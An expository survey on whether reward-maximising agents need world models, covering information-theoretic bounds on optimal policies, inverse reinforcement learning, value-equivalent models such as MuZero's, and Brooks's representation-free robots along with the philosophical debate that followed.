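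In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how many bits of information one optimal policy gives about the environment. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. They assume an outsider who starts with a uniform prior, treating every possible transition function as equally likely, and then learns which deterministic policy is optimal for a known reward. They prove that, with n states and m actions, this policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. The result holds for any reward that is a non-constant function of the state, whether the agent maximises the reward's discounted total, its average over time or, with minor conditions, its total over a fixed number of steps.

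The proof uses a symmetry between actions. If two policies differ only in state 1, where one chooses L and the other R, then each environment in which the first is optimal has a counterpart in which L and R swap transition probabilities in that state. The second policy moves through the counterpart exactly as the first moves through the original, so it collects the same rewards and is optimal there. This swap pairs the environments one to one and preserves volume, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of the space of environments. The same argument works for any two policies. Harwood and colleagues also show that environments with more than one optimal policy take up no volume, so the mⁿ deterministic policies divide the space equally. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to a fraction 1/mⁿ of the space, and the logarithm of mⁿ is n log m.

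With three states and two actions, this is 3 bits, one per state. The three-state environment used here is one of the exceptions with no volume, because both actions are optimal in states 2 and 3. With 20 states and 5 actions, the policy carries 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits, or about 1/40 of a bit for each of the 1,900 free probabilities.

The symmetry holds only if the reward doesn't depend on the action. If taking L paid a large enough bonus, L would be optimal in every environment and the policy would reveal nothing about which one the agent was in. The figure also depends on the prior. Harwood and colleagues show that it stays at n log₂ m for any prior that doesn't change when the actions in a state swap labels. For other priors, n log₂ m is an upper limit on the average. If the outsider were already 90% sure, independently for each of three states, that L was the better action, the policy would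 carry only 1.4 bits on average instead of 3.

Harwood and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the "implicit world model" that optimality requires, which is a generous use of the term. Their bound, n log₂ m bits, is also the number of bits needed to write down which of m actions the policy chooses in each of n states, so the theorem means that, under a symmetric prior, all of the policy's content is information about the environment. But that information need not put any useful bound on the error in a transition probability. Suppose the outsider knows everything about the three-state environment except how likely L and R are to lead from state 1 to state 2 rather than state 3. The outsider learns from the optimal policy that L is more likely than R to lead to state 2. The probability for L could still be almost anything between 0 and 1, so the guess that minimizes the worst-case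 error is still 0.5, and it could still be off by as much as 0.5, as it could before the outsider saw the policy.

The table below compares the kinds of evidence for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where every transition probability is above zero.

| What the outsider has | Free dimensions left, out of 1,900 |
|---|---|
| One optimal policy for one state reward | 1,900 |
| One Q-table and its reward | 1,800 |
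| Optimal actions for every reward on states and actions | 380 |
| Optimal actions for every reward on states, actions and next states | 0 |
| Q-tables for almost any 19 known rewards | 0 |

The single policy rules out some environments but doesn't fix any relation between the probabilities. All 1,900 dimensions remain free because small changes to the probabilities usually don't change the optimal actions.

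### Inferring rewards and beliefs from behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually face the opposite problem. They know the dynamics and try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Here too, many answers fit the evidence, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses this ambiguity. An agent that chooses L in state 1 might be rewarded for choosing L, rewarded for reaching state 2 or penalised for reaching state 3. It might even have a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Reward shaping, which added no information about the dynamics, also makes the reward harder to identify, because it changes the reward without changing which policies are optimal.

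If neither the reward nor the dynamics are known, different combinations of the two can explain the same action. The agent might choose L because it wants to reach state 2 and L usually leads there, or because it wants to reach state 3 and wrongly believes that L leads there. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how a method that estimates both at once, only by making the observed actions look good, will raise the reward and also alter the agent's presumed dynamics so that those actions lead to better states. The method then can't distinguish a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics, so it needs a prior or some other constraint on both.

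*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) estimates the two together for a more practical reason. Earlier methods for unknown dynamics needed either extra transition samples or demonstrations that covered the dynamics well. But a demonstrator chooses actions based on where they lead, so its choices are also evidence about the dynamics. Herman and colleagues used this evidence to estimate rewards and transitions more accurately, and from less data, in a synthetic environment and a transfer task.

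Inferring an agent's beliefs in this way requires an assumption about how it turns beliefs into actions. Researchers commonly assume that the agent chooses better actions more often but not always, with odds that depend on the difference between the actions' Q-values. How often it chooses L over R then reveals the size of that difference as well as its sign, whereas a deterministic policy reveals only the sign. In the three-state environment, the difference is 0.30, which is also the gap between the two actions' probabilities of reaching state 2 (0.8 and 0.5). Even an outsider who knew the reward and the exact rule for choosing would learn only this gap from the agent's choices in state 1, because an agent that believed the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 would choose L just as often.

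## Models that predict only what matters for value

A Q-table leaves most transition probabilities open, so many different environments fit the same values. This makes it hard for an outsider to infer the dynamics, but it helps the designer of a model-based agent. If the agent needs a model only to work out values, it can use whichever of those environments is easiest to learn or store, even if the predicted states are wrong. In 2017, Farahmand and colleagues proposed training models to produce accurate values and called the approach value-aware model learning. The best-known program with such a model is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019.

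### Value equivalence

A model in this setting consists of an expected reward r(s, a) for each state and action and a transition function P. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state. Given a policy π, the model turns v into a new function:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) × [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) v(s') ]

The Bellman operator for a policy π takes a function v, which assigns a number to each state, and returns an updated function. The new number for a state is the expected reward from acting once according to π plus the expected discounted v of the next state. Applying the operator repeatedly converges to the value function of π, whatever v was at the start.

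*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if their Bellman operators give the same result for every policy and function in those sets. The definition does not separately constrain the states that the models predict.

In the three-state environment, the expected rewards in state 1 are 0.8 for L and 0.5 for R, the same as each action's probability of leading to state 2. Suppose a model has the same expected rewards, but both actions always lead from state 1 to state 2. If v is y for both states 2 and 3, the model and the environment both give 0.8 + 0.9y for L and 0.5 + 0.9y for R. If v is 1 for state 2 and 0 elsewhere, the environment gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 for L, but the model gives 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.70. The two are therefore value equivalent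 for all policies and every function with the same value at states 2 and 3, but not for all functions.

That is enough for planning. States 2 and 3 both lead straight back to state 1 without a reward, so if a function gives them the same value, its Bellman update does too. A planner that starts with every value at zero therefore always gives the two states equal values, and it reaches the same solution with the wrong model as with the right one. Grimm and colleagues prove this for any family of functions that Bellman updates never leave, provided the model is equivalent for that family and for all policies.

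### How the set of acceptable models shrinks

Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule models out. When the expected rewards are known, a new function rules out no models if it is a linear combination of functions already in the set. Nor does a new policy if, in each state, it is a combination of policies already in the set. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave the transition probabilities at most S(SA − mk) free dimensions, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

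For 20 states and 5 actions, the bound is 2,000 − 20mk. Five policies, each always taking a different action, cover every action in every state. Each independent function then lowers the bound by 100, so with 20 functions it reaches zero and only the true environment remains. As with Q-tables, 19 suitable functions are enough. With a single policy, even 20 functions leave up to 1,600 dimensions free, because they don't constrain the model for actions the policy doesn't take.

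The usual way to learn a model is maximum likelihood, which selects the transition probabilities that make the observed transitions most probable. If the agent can't represent the environment exactly, this may give worse values than necessary. One of Grimm and colleagues' proofs suggests a simple example. Suppose that for each state and action the agent can store only the probability of staying put, and has to divide the rest equally between the other two states. L never leaves the agent in state 1, so maximum likelihood sets the probability of staying there to 0 and gives states 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose also that the only function that matters is 1 for state 3 and 0 elsewhere. Its correct average after L is 0.2, but the maximum-likelihood model gives 0.5. A model with a 0.6 probability of staying in state 1 gives exactly 0.2, although it is badly wrong about where L leads.

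Grimm and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on three small tasks: four rooms (a grid world), catch, and cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. For each task, they collected transitions with a random policy and trained two models, one by maximum likelihood and one for value equivalence. They then planned with each model and measured how well the resulting policy did in the real task. They limited the models' capacity by restricting the rank of the transition matrix or of the neural network's layers. Over 30 runs per setting, the value-equivalent models mostly produced better policies. On four rooms and catch, in the comparison that used the value functions of random policies, they did better at every capacity, with the largest gap at the lowest capacity.

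### Proper value equivalence

A model doesn't have to give the right update for every function to be useful for planning, because most functions aren't the value of any policy. In the three-state environment, states 2 and 3 have the same value under every policy that depends only on the current state. A function that gives them different values rules out the model that always leads to state 2, but evaluating a policy never produces such a function.

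*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) dropped the unnecessary functions by applying the Bellman operator k times before comparing the model's results with the environment's. As k grows without limit, every starting function converges to the policy's value function, so the model only has to give each policy in a chosen set the same value as the environment does. Such a model is called proper value equivalent for those policies.

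The table gives three wrong models of the three-state environment. In all of them, states 2 and 3 lead back to state 1 as usual. The last three columns contain the value of state 1 for an agent that always takes L there, one that takes L or R with equal probability, and one that always takes R.

| Model | L leads to | R leads to | Expected rewards for L and R | Always L | Half and half | Always R |
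|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 2 (0.8) or 3 (0.2) | 2 (0.5) or 3 (0.5) | 0.80 and 0.50 | 4.21 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Always to state 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 and 0.50 | 4.21 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Both actions sluggish | 1 (0.5) or 2 (0.5) | 1 (0.5) or 2 (0.5) | 0.61 and 0.38 | 4.21 | 3.42 | 2.63 |
| Only L sluggish | 1 (0.5) or 2 (0.5) | 2 | 0.61 and 0.50 | 4.21 | 3.32 | 2.63 |

The model that always leads to state 2 gives every policy its correct value, even though an agent that starts in state 1 never visits state 3 in that model. When both actions are sluggish, failed moves waste less time, but the lower expected rewards exactly cancel this advantage for every policy. So knowing the value of every policy isn't enough to determine the transitions or the expected rewards.

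Planning with either of these models is still optimal. If every policy has the same value in the model as in the environment, the policy that is best in one is best in the other. Grimm and colleagues prove that it is enough for the model to give the right values for all deterministic policies, and that this weaker requirement can allow more models. For example, the model in which only L is sluggish undervalues the policy that mixes L and R, at 3.32 instead of 3.42, but it values the deterministic policies correctly, and L still comes out best. Without further information, it isn't safe to leave out even one deterministic policy, because if that policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it and the planner may choose another.

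In general, a model can have any dynamics for features of the state that never affect value, such as the background of an image. This freedom assumes that policies choose actions based only on the current state, a limit the table doesn't show. Suppose an agent took L after visiting state 2 and R after visiting state 3. The model that always leads to state 2 would overvalue this policy, because in that model the agent would never take R.

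Grimm and colleagues illustrated these results with a random version of the four-rooms grid. They trained 120 models for each of six objectives, which ranged from one application of the Bellman operator to infinitely many. The models varied more when the objective used more applications. One of the proper value-equivalent models allowed many diagonal moves that the real grid doesn't. When they reduced the models' capacity, models trained only on deterministic policies led to better plans than models trained on all policies.

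### When the reward moves

A value-equivalent model is reliable only for the reward it was built for. If the reward of 1 moves from entering state 2 to entering state 3, a planner with the true transition probabilities can switch to R at once. But a planner that uses the new reward with the model that always leads to state 2 calculates a value of zero for both actions, so it has no reason to prefer R. If it keeps the old expected rewards, it continues to choose L.

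The agent could learn the new expected rewards of 0.2 and 0.5 by trying L and R again, as a Q-learner would have to, although the planner could then recalculate all the values at once. To plan for either reward without this new experience, the agent needs a model that also gives the right update for a function that distinguishes state 2 from state 3. Only the true probabilities satisfy both this requirement and the earlier ones on updates.

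### Bisimulation

Bisimulation also simplifies an environment while preserving value, but it does so by merging states. Two states belong in the same group if every action has the same expected reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability. In the three-state environment, states 2 and 3 form a group because every action in either state gives no reward and leads to state 1. In the resulting two-state environment, both actions in state 1 lead to the group, with expected rewards of 0.8 and 0.5.

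This is almost the same as the model that always leads to state 2, and it also loses the information that the agent needs when the reward moves. The model in which both actions are sluggish shows the difference between bisimulation and proper value equivalence more clearly. It is proper value equivalent, but its expected rewards and its probability of leaving state 1 are wrong, so it doesn't describe the merged environment correctly. Bisimulation requires the transitions between groups to be right, while proper value equivalence lets errors in transitions and rewards cancel. According to Grimm and colleagues, the two also have different purposes, since bisimulation guides the choice of a state representation and proper value equivalence guides the learning of a model once there is a representation.

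### What MuZero's model learns to predict

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero plays board games by searching through future moves using rules supplied to it. MuZero instead learns a model made of three neural-network functions.

MuZero's representation function turns recent observations, such as images of an Atari screen, into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. The dynamics function predicts the immediate reward and next hidden state that follow from a given hidden state and possible action. The prediction function estimates a hidden state's value and produces a policy, a probability for each action. MuZero can follow a sequence of imagined actions by applying the dynamics function repeatedly, without producing an image of the board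 or screen.

MuZero trains on sequences of real experience. It encodes the observations at the start of a sequence, then feeds the actions the agent actually took into the dynamics function, one at a time, for five steps. At each step, training adjusts all three functions together to bring the predicted reward, value and policy closer to their targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the rewards from the next several steps plus a later value estimate from the search. The policy target is the distribution of moves that the search favoured at that point. The training objective does not require the hidden state to match the real state or to contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

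To choose a move, MuZero runs Monte Carlo tree search over hidden states. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows a path of actions, favoring those with high estimated values and those to which the learned policy assigns high probability but which the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function computes the next hidden state and reward, and the prediction function estimates that state's value. The search then updates the estimates along the path. After 800 simulations in a board game or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search tried each one.

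MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent at the time. In Go, MuZero played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the real rules, even in searches of up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

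Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues proved that the squared error in proper value equivalence for the policy that collected the data is at most a constant multiple of MuZero's loss. If training brought the loss to zero, the model would give that policy its correct value. But planning is guaranteed to be optimal only if the model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, and with 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion of them. Grimm and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by storing MuZero's past policies and training the model on their values as well. With 500 million frames of experience, this slightly improved the median score on the 57 Atari games.

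### Testing the model on other policies

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model predicts value correctly for policies other than the one that produced its training data. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the total discounted reward the model predicted with the total in the real environment.

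Even for the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were accurate only over short horizons. The error grew as the horizon lengthened to the number of steps used in training, which was ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy it predicted most accurately.

He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also took models from different stages of training and used them to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later policies. This is a problem for planning because a search can't identify a better policy if the model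 gives that policy the wrong value. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the learned policy from the search, so that the search no longer favoured the agent's usual actions, and replaced the learned value estimates with random play inside the model. Planning still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they put the learned policy back, planning improved on that policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with the true dynamics, but did not improve on it in Breakout.

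He and colleagues concluded that the learned policy helps MuZero in part by keeping the search among actions for which the model is accurate. This would also explain how MuZero could search so deeply in Go, where the learned policy guided it. The complete failures are harder to interpret because the search in Lunar Lander could extend to 128 steps, while training had covered only ten. MuZero doesn't normally need such long simulations, since it can stop early and use its value estimate. The test of short action sequences avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the model is less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour.

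### Bias when outcomes are random

The three tasks in that study were deterministic. Random outcomes cause a different problem, which concerns the training objective itself.

*λ-models* (2023) had already shown that value-aware models can predict just a single next state, because they need only the average value of the possible next states. It also showed that MuZero's way of training the model and the values together is biased in random environments, even if the agent can represent the true dynamics.

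Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, traced the bias to its source and proposed a correction. Suppose that the function of interest is 1 for state 2 and 0 for state 3, and that a model predicts state 2 after L with probability q. The right answer is q = 0.8. Value-aware training samples a next state from the model, takes the real next state from the data and penalises the squared difference between their values. Here the difference is 1 if the states differ and 0 if they match, so the average penalty is

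0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

The penalty is lowest at q = 1, where the model always predicts state 2. More data doesn't help, because this wrong model has a penalty of 0.2 and the true model has 0.32. The penalty is too high for stochastic models because it includes the variance of their own predictions, which is q(1 − q) here. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from several samples and subtract it. The corrected penalty is q² − 1.6q + 0.8, which is lowest at the true value, q = 0.8.

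MuZero also uses this kind of comparison to train its value estimates, and the bias remains there even if the model is perfect. When the model predicts state 2, the real next state is still state 3 a fifth of the time, so training pulls the value of state 2 towards the average of 0.8. The same happens to the value of state 3. This leaves the average after L correct but gives both states the wrong value. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model and an ordinary value-learning method for the values.

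A model that predicts a single next state avoids the variance problem, and most MuZero-style agents use one. Voelcker and colleagues prove that such a model can be enough even in a random environment, if the states form a connected space and the dynamics and values are continuous. Under those conditions, some state always has a value equal to the average value of the possible next states. In the example, that state would be worth 0.8 and lie somewhere between states 2 and 3, though L might never lead to it.

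In tests on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss generally gave the most accurate values, except when the environments were nearly deterministic. The correction clearly helped MuZero-style training with stochastic models on simulated humanoid tasks but made less difference on tasks with a simulated robot dog. The humanoid agents also needed an additional loss that trained the model to predict the encoding of the next state. Several recent agents with value-aware models include a loss of this kind, so they learn to predict some features of the next state that the theory of value equivalence doesn't require. Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used one because value estimates are too inaccurate early in training to teach the model much.

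### Whether a value-equivalent model is a world model

MuZero's designers built a dynamics function and a search that uses it to plan. The function predicts hidden states that have no fixed meaning. It counts as a world model under a definition that requires only a planning component, but not under one that requires predictions of the environment's own states.

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots the hidden states of MuZero after training on MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The encoder's hidden states largely preserved the layout of the car's positions and velocities, with some regions stretched or compressed, so they represented the present state fairly well. But when the dynamics function predicted the hidden states for a sequence of actions, the predictions moved into a different region from the encodings of the real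 states those actions led to. Even the encoder may not count as having learned a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, because position and velocity were already in the input.

Value equivalence for a single reward doesn't guarantee an approximate transition function with bounded error. The model that always leads to state 2 has an error of 0.2 for L and 0.5 for R. A model in which L always leads to state 3, with the same expected reward of 0.8, would also give every policy its right value, but its error would be 0.8. If L in fact always led to state 2, the error could be as large as 1, the maximum possible. Even an outsider who knew that entering state 2 gave a reward of 1 couldn't reliably recover the probability of 0.8 from a model's expected reward for L. The model with two sluggish actions has equally good values, but its expected reward for L would give a probability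 of 0.61.

A value-equivalent model must capture more of the environment as it has to give the right values for more goals and policies. *VPFlow* (2026) applies value equivalence to agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of data. For a given goal, a predicted state is acceptable if it has the same value as the true one, so two places equally far from the goal may be interchangeable. If those places are at different distances from another goal, a model that has to give the right values for both goals must distinguish them. With enough different goals and policies, only the true transition function gives the right values for all of them.

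## Robots built to act without internal representations

A value-equivalent model leaves out whatever doesn't affect value, but the agent still plans with it. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a robot could often act intelligently with no model, because it could look at the world again instead. This view later became a target of the necessity theorems. People designed the behaviour of Brooks's robots, whereas a Q-learner learns its behaviour from rewards, so the robots also raise the question of whether a machine has a model if only its designer used one.

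### Sensing instead of modelling

In the mid-1980s most researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into sensing, planning and execution, as Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures*. The sensing part turned sonar or camera data into a model of the surroundings, the planning part used the model to choose a sequence of actions, and the execution part carried them out. Any errors or outdated information in the model also affected the plan.

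In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) replaced the robot's internal model with frequent sensing, arguing that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the robot only has to sense the right things often enough.

A robot can sense its surroundings again instead of storing a representation of their present state, and this often works better. But sensing can't show the robot the result of an action it hasn't taken. In place of prediction, Brooks relied on reactions that the designers had chosen because they usually work, and the robot could correct a mistake once its sensors picked up the result. A Q-learner also gets its current state from the environment at every step, but it replaces prediction with learned values.

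In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks still considered map making "of crucial importance" and wrote that a robot living among people must model the world in three dimensions. By 1990 he thought the need for traditional symbolic representations "soon fades entirely" once a designer connects a robot properly to the physical world.

### The subsumption architecture

Brooks divided the control system by behaviour instead of by processing stage. The 1986 paper lists eight levels of competence:

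| Level | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects, moving or still |
| 1 | Wander without hitting things |
| 2 | Explore by heading for distant places that look reachable |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes |
| 4 | Notice changes in the fixed surroundings |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them |
| 6 | Make and carry out plans to change the world |
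| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans accordingly |

The designer first builds and debugs a complete robot that can do only level 0, then adds a layer for each higher level in turn, without altering the layers below. Each layer connects sensors to motors through a network of small finite-state machines, devices that switch between a fixed number of internal states. The machines send each other short messages over wires and share no memory.

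A higher layer takes control by replacing a message inside a lower layer with its own, which Brooks called suppression, or by blocking a message, which he called inhibition. Both effects wear off quickly. In most of the robots Brooks described in 1990, a suppressing message lasted two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so the lower layer regained control within about a tenth of a second if the higher one stopped sending. The robot could therefore lose its more advanced abilities and still avoid walls.

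Brooks (1985) had demonstrated the design on a detailed simulation of a robot, in a memo with the same title as the 1986 paper. By 1986 the design controlled a real robot, which wandered around laboratory areas and computer rooms that nobody had specially prepared.

### What the robots did

Allen, the first of them, had sonar sensors and ran its control program on a separate computer. Its lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance. An object 1 metre to the left would push four times as hard as one 2 metres to the right, so the robot would move right. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. The second layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the push from obstacles. The third looked for distant places and steered towards them. Obstacle avoidance could push Allen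 off this course, so the third layer measured the robot's movement from its wheels and sent corrections.

Brooks's robot Allen stayed in the middle of a room until someone approached, then moved away without hitting anything. It stored no map of the room, though Brooks called the repulsive forces that steered it away from obstacles an "internal representation". He objected mainly to a central description made of symbols for objects and their properties.

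Herbert had the harder task of wandering around offices, finding empty soda cans on people's desks and taking them away. It had 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, a laser system for measuring depth and an arm with its own sensors. The modules that produced its behaviour sent each other no messages. When the can finder had lined the robot up with a can, the wheels stopped, and the arm's controller, which monitored the wheels, began to move the arm. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it, although nothing in the program described that situation.

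Herbert used the position of its own body to pass information from one behaviour to another. This worked because, in the offices where it operated, stopped wheels usually meant that a can was in front of it. The designer had to know about that regularity, but Herbert needed only the connection from wheels to arm. Brooks described what Herbert could do, but he didn't report how often it succeeded in fetching a can or compare it with a robot that planned. The demonstration therefore shows that a robot can do the task without a central model, but not which design is better.

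Genghis, a 1-kilogram, six-legged robot, walked over rough ground. Successive layers of its control network made it stand up, walk without sensing, adjust to uneven ground using force sensors, lift its legs over obstacles and follow people by their body heat. It had no central record of its position or posture, and separate parts of the network controlled the motors on a single leg. Brooks attributed its robustness on rough ground to this distributed control, but again offered no comparison.

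Toto, another robot from the same laboratory, did build a map. As it followed walls and corridors, it assigned a spare behaviour module to each new landmark it recognised and linked the modules for neighbouring landmarks. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, activation spread from that destination's module through the links and directed the robot there. Maja Matarić, who worked on Toto, later added expectations about the next landmark, which helped the robot recover when it was lost.

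Toto's links recorded which place leads to which, and the robot used them to choose its route, so they were a planning component even if no single data structure contained the map. Brooks rightly presented Toto as evidence that his approach could handle maps. Toto is also evidence that a robot that has to reach places it can't currently sense needs some record of how those places connect, or at least a stored direction for every pair of place and goal.

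### What the designer knows and what the machine stores

Philip Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi (1987) applied similar ideas to the video game Pengo, in which a penguin moves around a maze of ice blocks and can kick them at the bees trying to kill it. Pengi picked out things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I'm about to kick". A network of logic gates then chose an action based on the output of Pengi's simulated visual system. The same wiring worked for any bee in a given role, so Pengi didn't need a separate rule for each bee. A conventional planner would have given each block and bee a name and coordinates, then searched through possible moves.

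Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling gave a more formal account in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties* (1986). In their approach, called situated automata, the designer describes the environment in logic, proves what must be true whenever the machine is in a given internal state, and builds a circuit that reacts accordingly. The circuit doesn't contain the description or carry out any of the proofs.

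They defined information by correlation. A machine in state x carries the information that p if p is true in every situation where the machine could be in state x. Suppose a robot sets a bit to 1 when its bumper touches something and resets it after backing up 20 centimetres. If obstacles never move, the designer can prove that whenever the bit is 1, an obstacle is within 20 centimetres of the bumper. If obstacles can move, the bit no longer carries that information, even though the circuit is the same. The bit's meaning depends on facts about the environment that only the designer has written down.

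In the even simpler case of the three-state environment, a designer who has compared how likely L and R are to lead to state 2 can build a machine that always outputs L. The machine is optimal without sensors or memory, and it doesn't store the probabilities the designer used.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, Kirsh (1991) distinguishes what a designer must know to build a competent robot from what the robot itself must represent. He suspected that reactive machines could handle difficult cases only if the designer had reasoned with concepts and then "compiled his answer". A proof that somebody or something must model the environment to produce a good machine would therefore not show that the machine itself has a model. Q-learning goes further than these designs, because even the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

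### Tasks about absent and abstract things

Kirsh accepted that a surprising amount of activity needs no reasoning. In a jigsaw puzzle, the shapes of a piece and a gap determine whether they fit, and a correct placement never spoils a later one, so a player with well-trained eyes can finish without thinking ahead. Kirsh called such behaviour "situation-determined" and argued that it is possible only if the environment contains enough perceptible cues and the available actions have no irreversible bad effects later.

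Many human activities don't meet these conditions. Kirsh's examples include predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against dangers that are out of sight, following a new recipe, working out how much paper it takes to wrap a package, and using language. Even making tea for guests requires counting cups and planning how they will fit on the tray before the more automatic work of pouring.

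The condition about irreversible effects is too strong, at least for an agent that observes the full state of a Markov decision process. Suppose state 1 had a third action that gave an immediate reward of 2 but left the agent permanently stuck with no further reward. Its Q-value would be 2, compared with 4.21 for L, so an agent with the correct Q-table would avoid the trap without looking ahead. But a Q-learner would have to fall into the trap during training to learn that value, and a designer would have to foresee the trap to put the value in the table.

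Kirsh's point about things out of sight is stronger. If the present observation doesn't determine what to do, the agent needs some memory of the past. For example, a person who hears that a friend has broken both legs can later recognise the friend on crutches from a distance, despite seeing nothing like that when they heard the news. Finite-state machines can store such facts, and Kirsh allowed that they might be enough when the future depends on the present in a simple way, but he doubted that they would be when the future branches in many directions.

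Kirsh's other objections are about generality. A grasping reflex that depends on the red streak and shiny surface of a cola can won't transfer to a coffee cup. A table that matched every combination of shape, weight, hardness and smoothness to a grip would be enormous. The same worry arose in the dispute over "universal plans", which prescribe an action for every situation. It would be easier to compute the object's centre of mass and suitable points for the fingers, properties that many objects share. This argument supports general intermediate representations, but a representation of an object's present shape is not a model of what happens when the robot moves it.

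Brooks had anticipated objections that his robots couldn't do some particular task. Nobody complains that a medical expert system can't climb mountains, he wrote, so physically grounded robots should also be allowed to progress one domain at a time. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to combine more than about a dozen behaviours productively or how to automate their design. He also argued that evolution suggests language and expert knowledge are fairly simple once an animal can move and sense well, since those earlier abilities took billions of years to evolve and the later ones took far less time. Kirsh replied that representations may instead explain the fast progress, because language let people store precise knowledge and pass it on.

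Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called the difficult cases "representation-hungry" and divided them into two kinds. Some require an agent to deal with what is absent, non-existent or merely possible, such as a choice between holiday destinations. Others require it to respond to a property with no common physical appearance, such as being valuable. A coin, a painting and a share certificate can all be valuable, but no simple sensor responds to all three. Clark and Toribio objected that the robots and other examples in the debate involved neither kind, so their success couldn't show that representations are unnecessary in general.

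Philosophers who reject representations reply that a past encounter can change a creature so that it acts appropriately towards something absent, even though the change does not describe that thing. An update to a Q-table is such a change. Some representation-hungry tasks therefore require memory or stored values but not a transition function. The case for a transition function is strongest when an agent must judge an action in a situation for which neither experience nor a designer has supplied a value.

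### Whether a steam-engine governor represents anything

Part of this dispute is about the word "representation". Kirsh pointed out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with features of the environment, such as the edges of objects. If that is enough to count as representation, the robots contain many representations. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks acknowledged that someone could map the state of the whole system onto another domain and call the result an implicit representation, but he declined to use the word that way.

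In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder used an even simpler machine, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and raise the arms, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed and calculating a correction, but the governor takes none of these steps. Van Gelder argued that the arms don't represent the speed. The arms and the engine continuously influence each other, and he thought equations for how they change together explain this better than saying that one represents the other.

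At a steady speed, though, the angle does give the speed exactly. If l is the length of an arm, Ω the speed of the spindle in radians per second and g the acceleration due to gravity, the angle θ between arm and spindle satisfies

cos θ = g / (l Ω²)

With arms half a metre long, the angle is 38 degrees at a speed of 5 and 57 degrees at a speed of 6. When the speed changes, the angle lags behind because the balls take time to move. William Bechtel replied to van Gelder in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed, since the valve responds to the angle, and this regulates the engine only because the angle corresponds to the speed.

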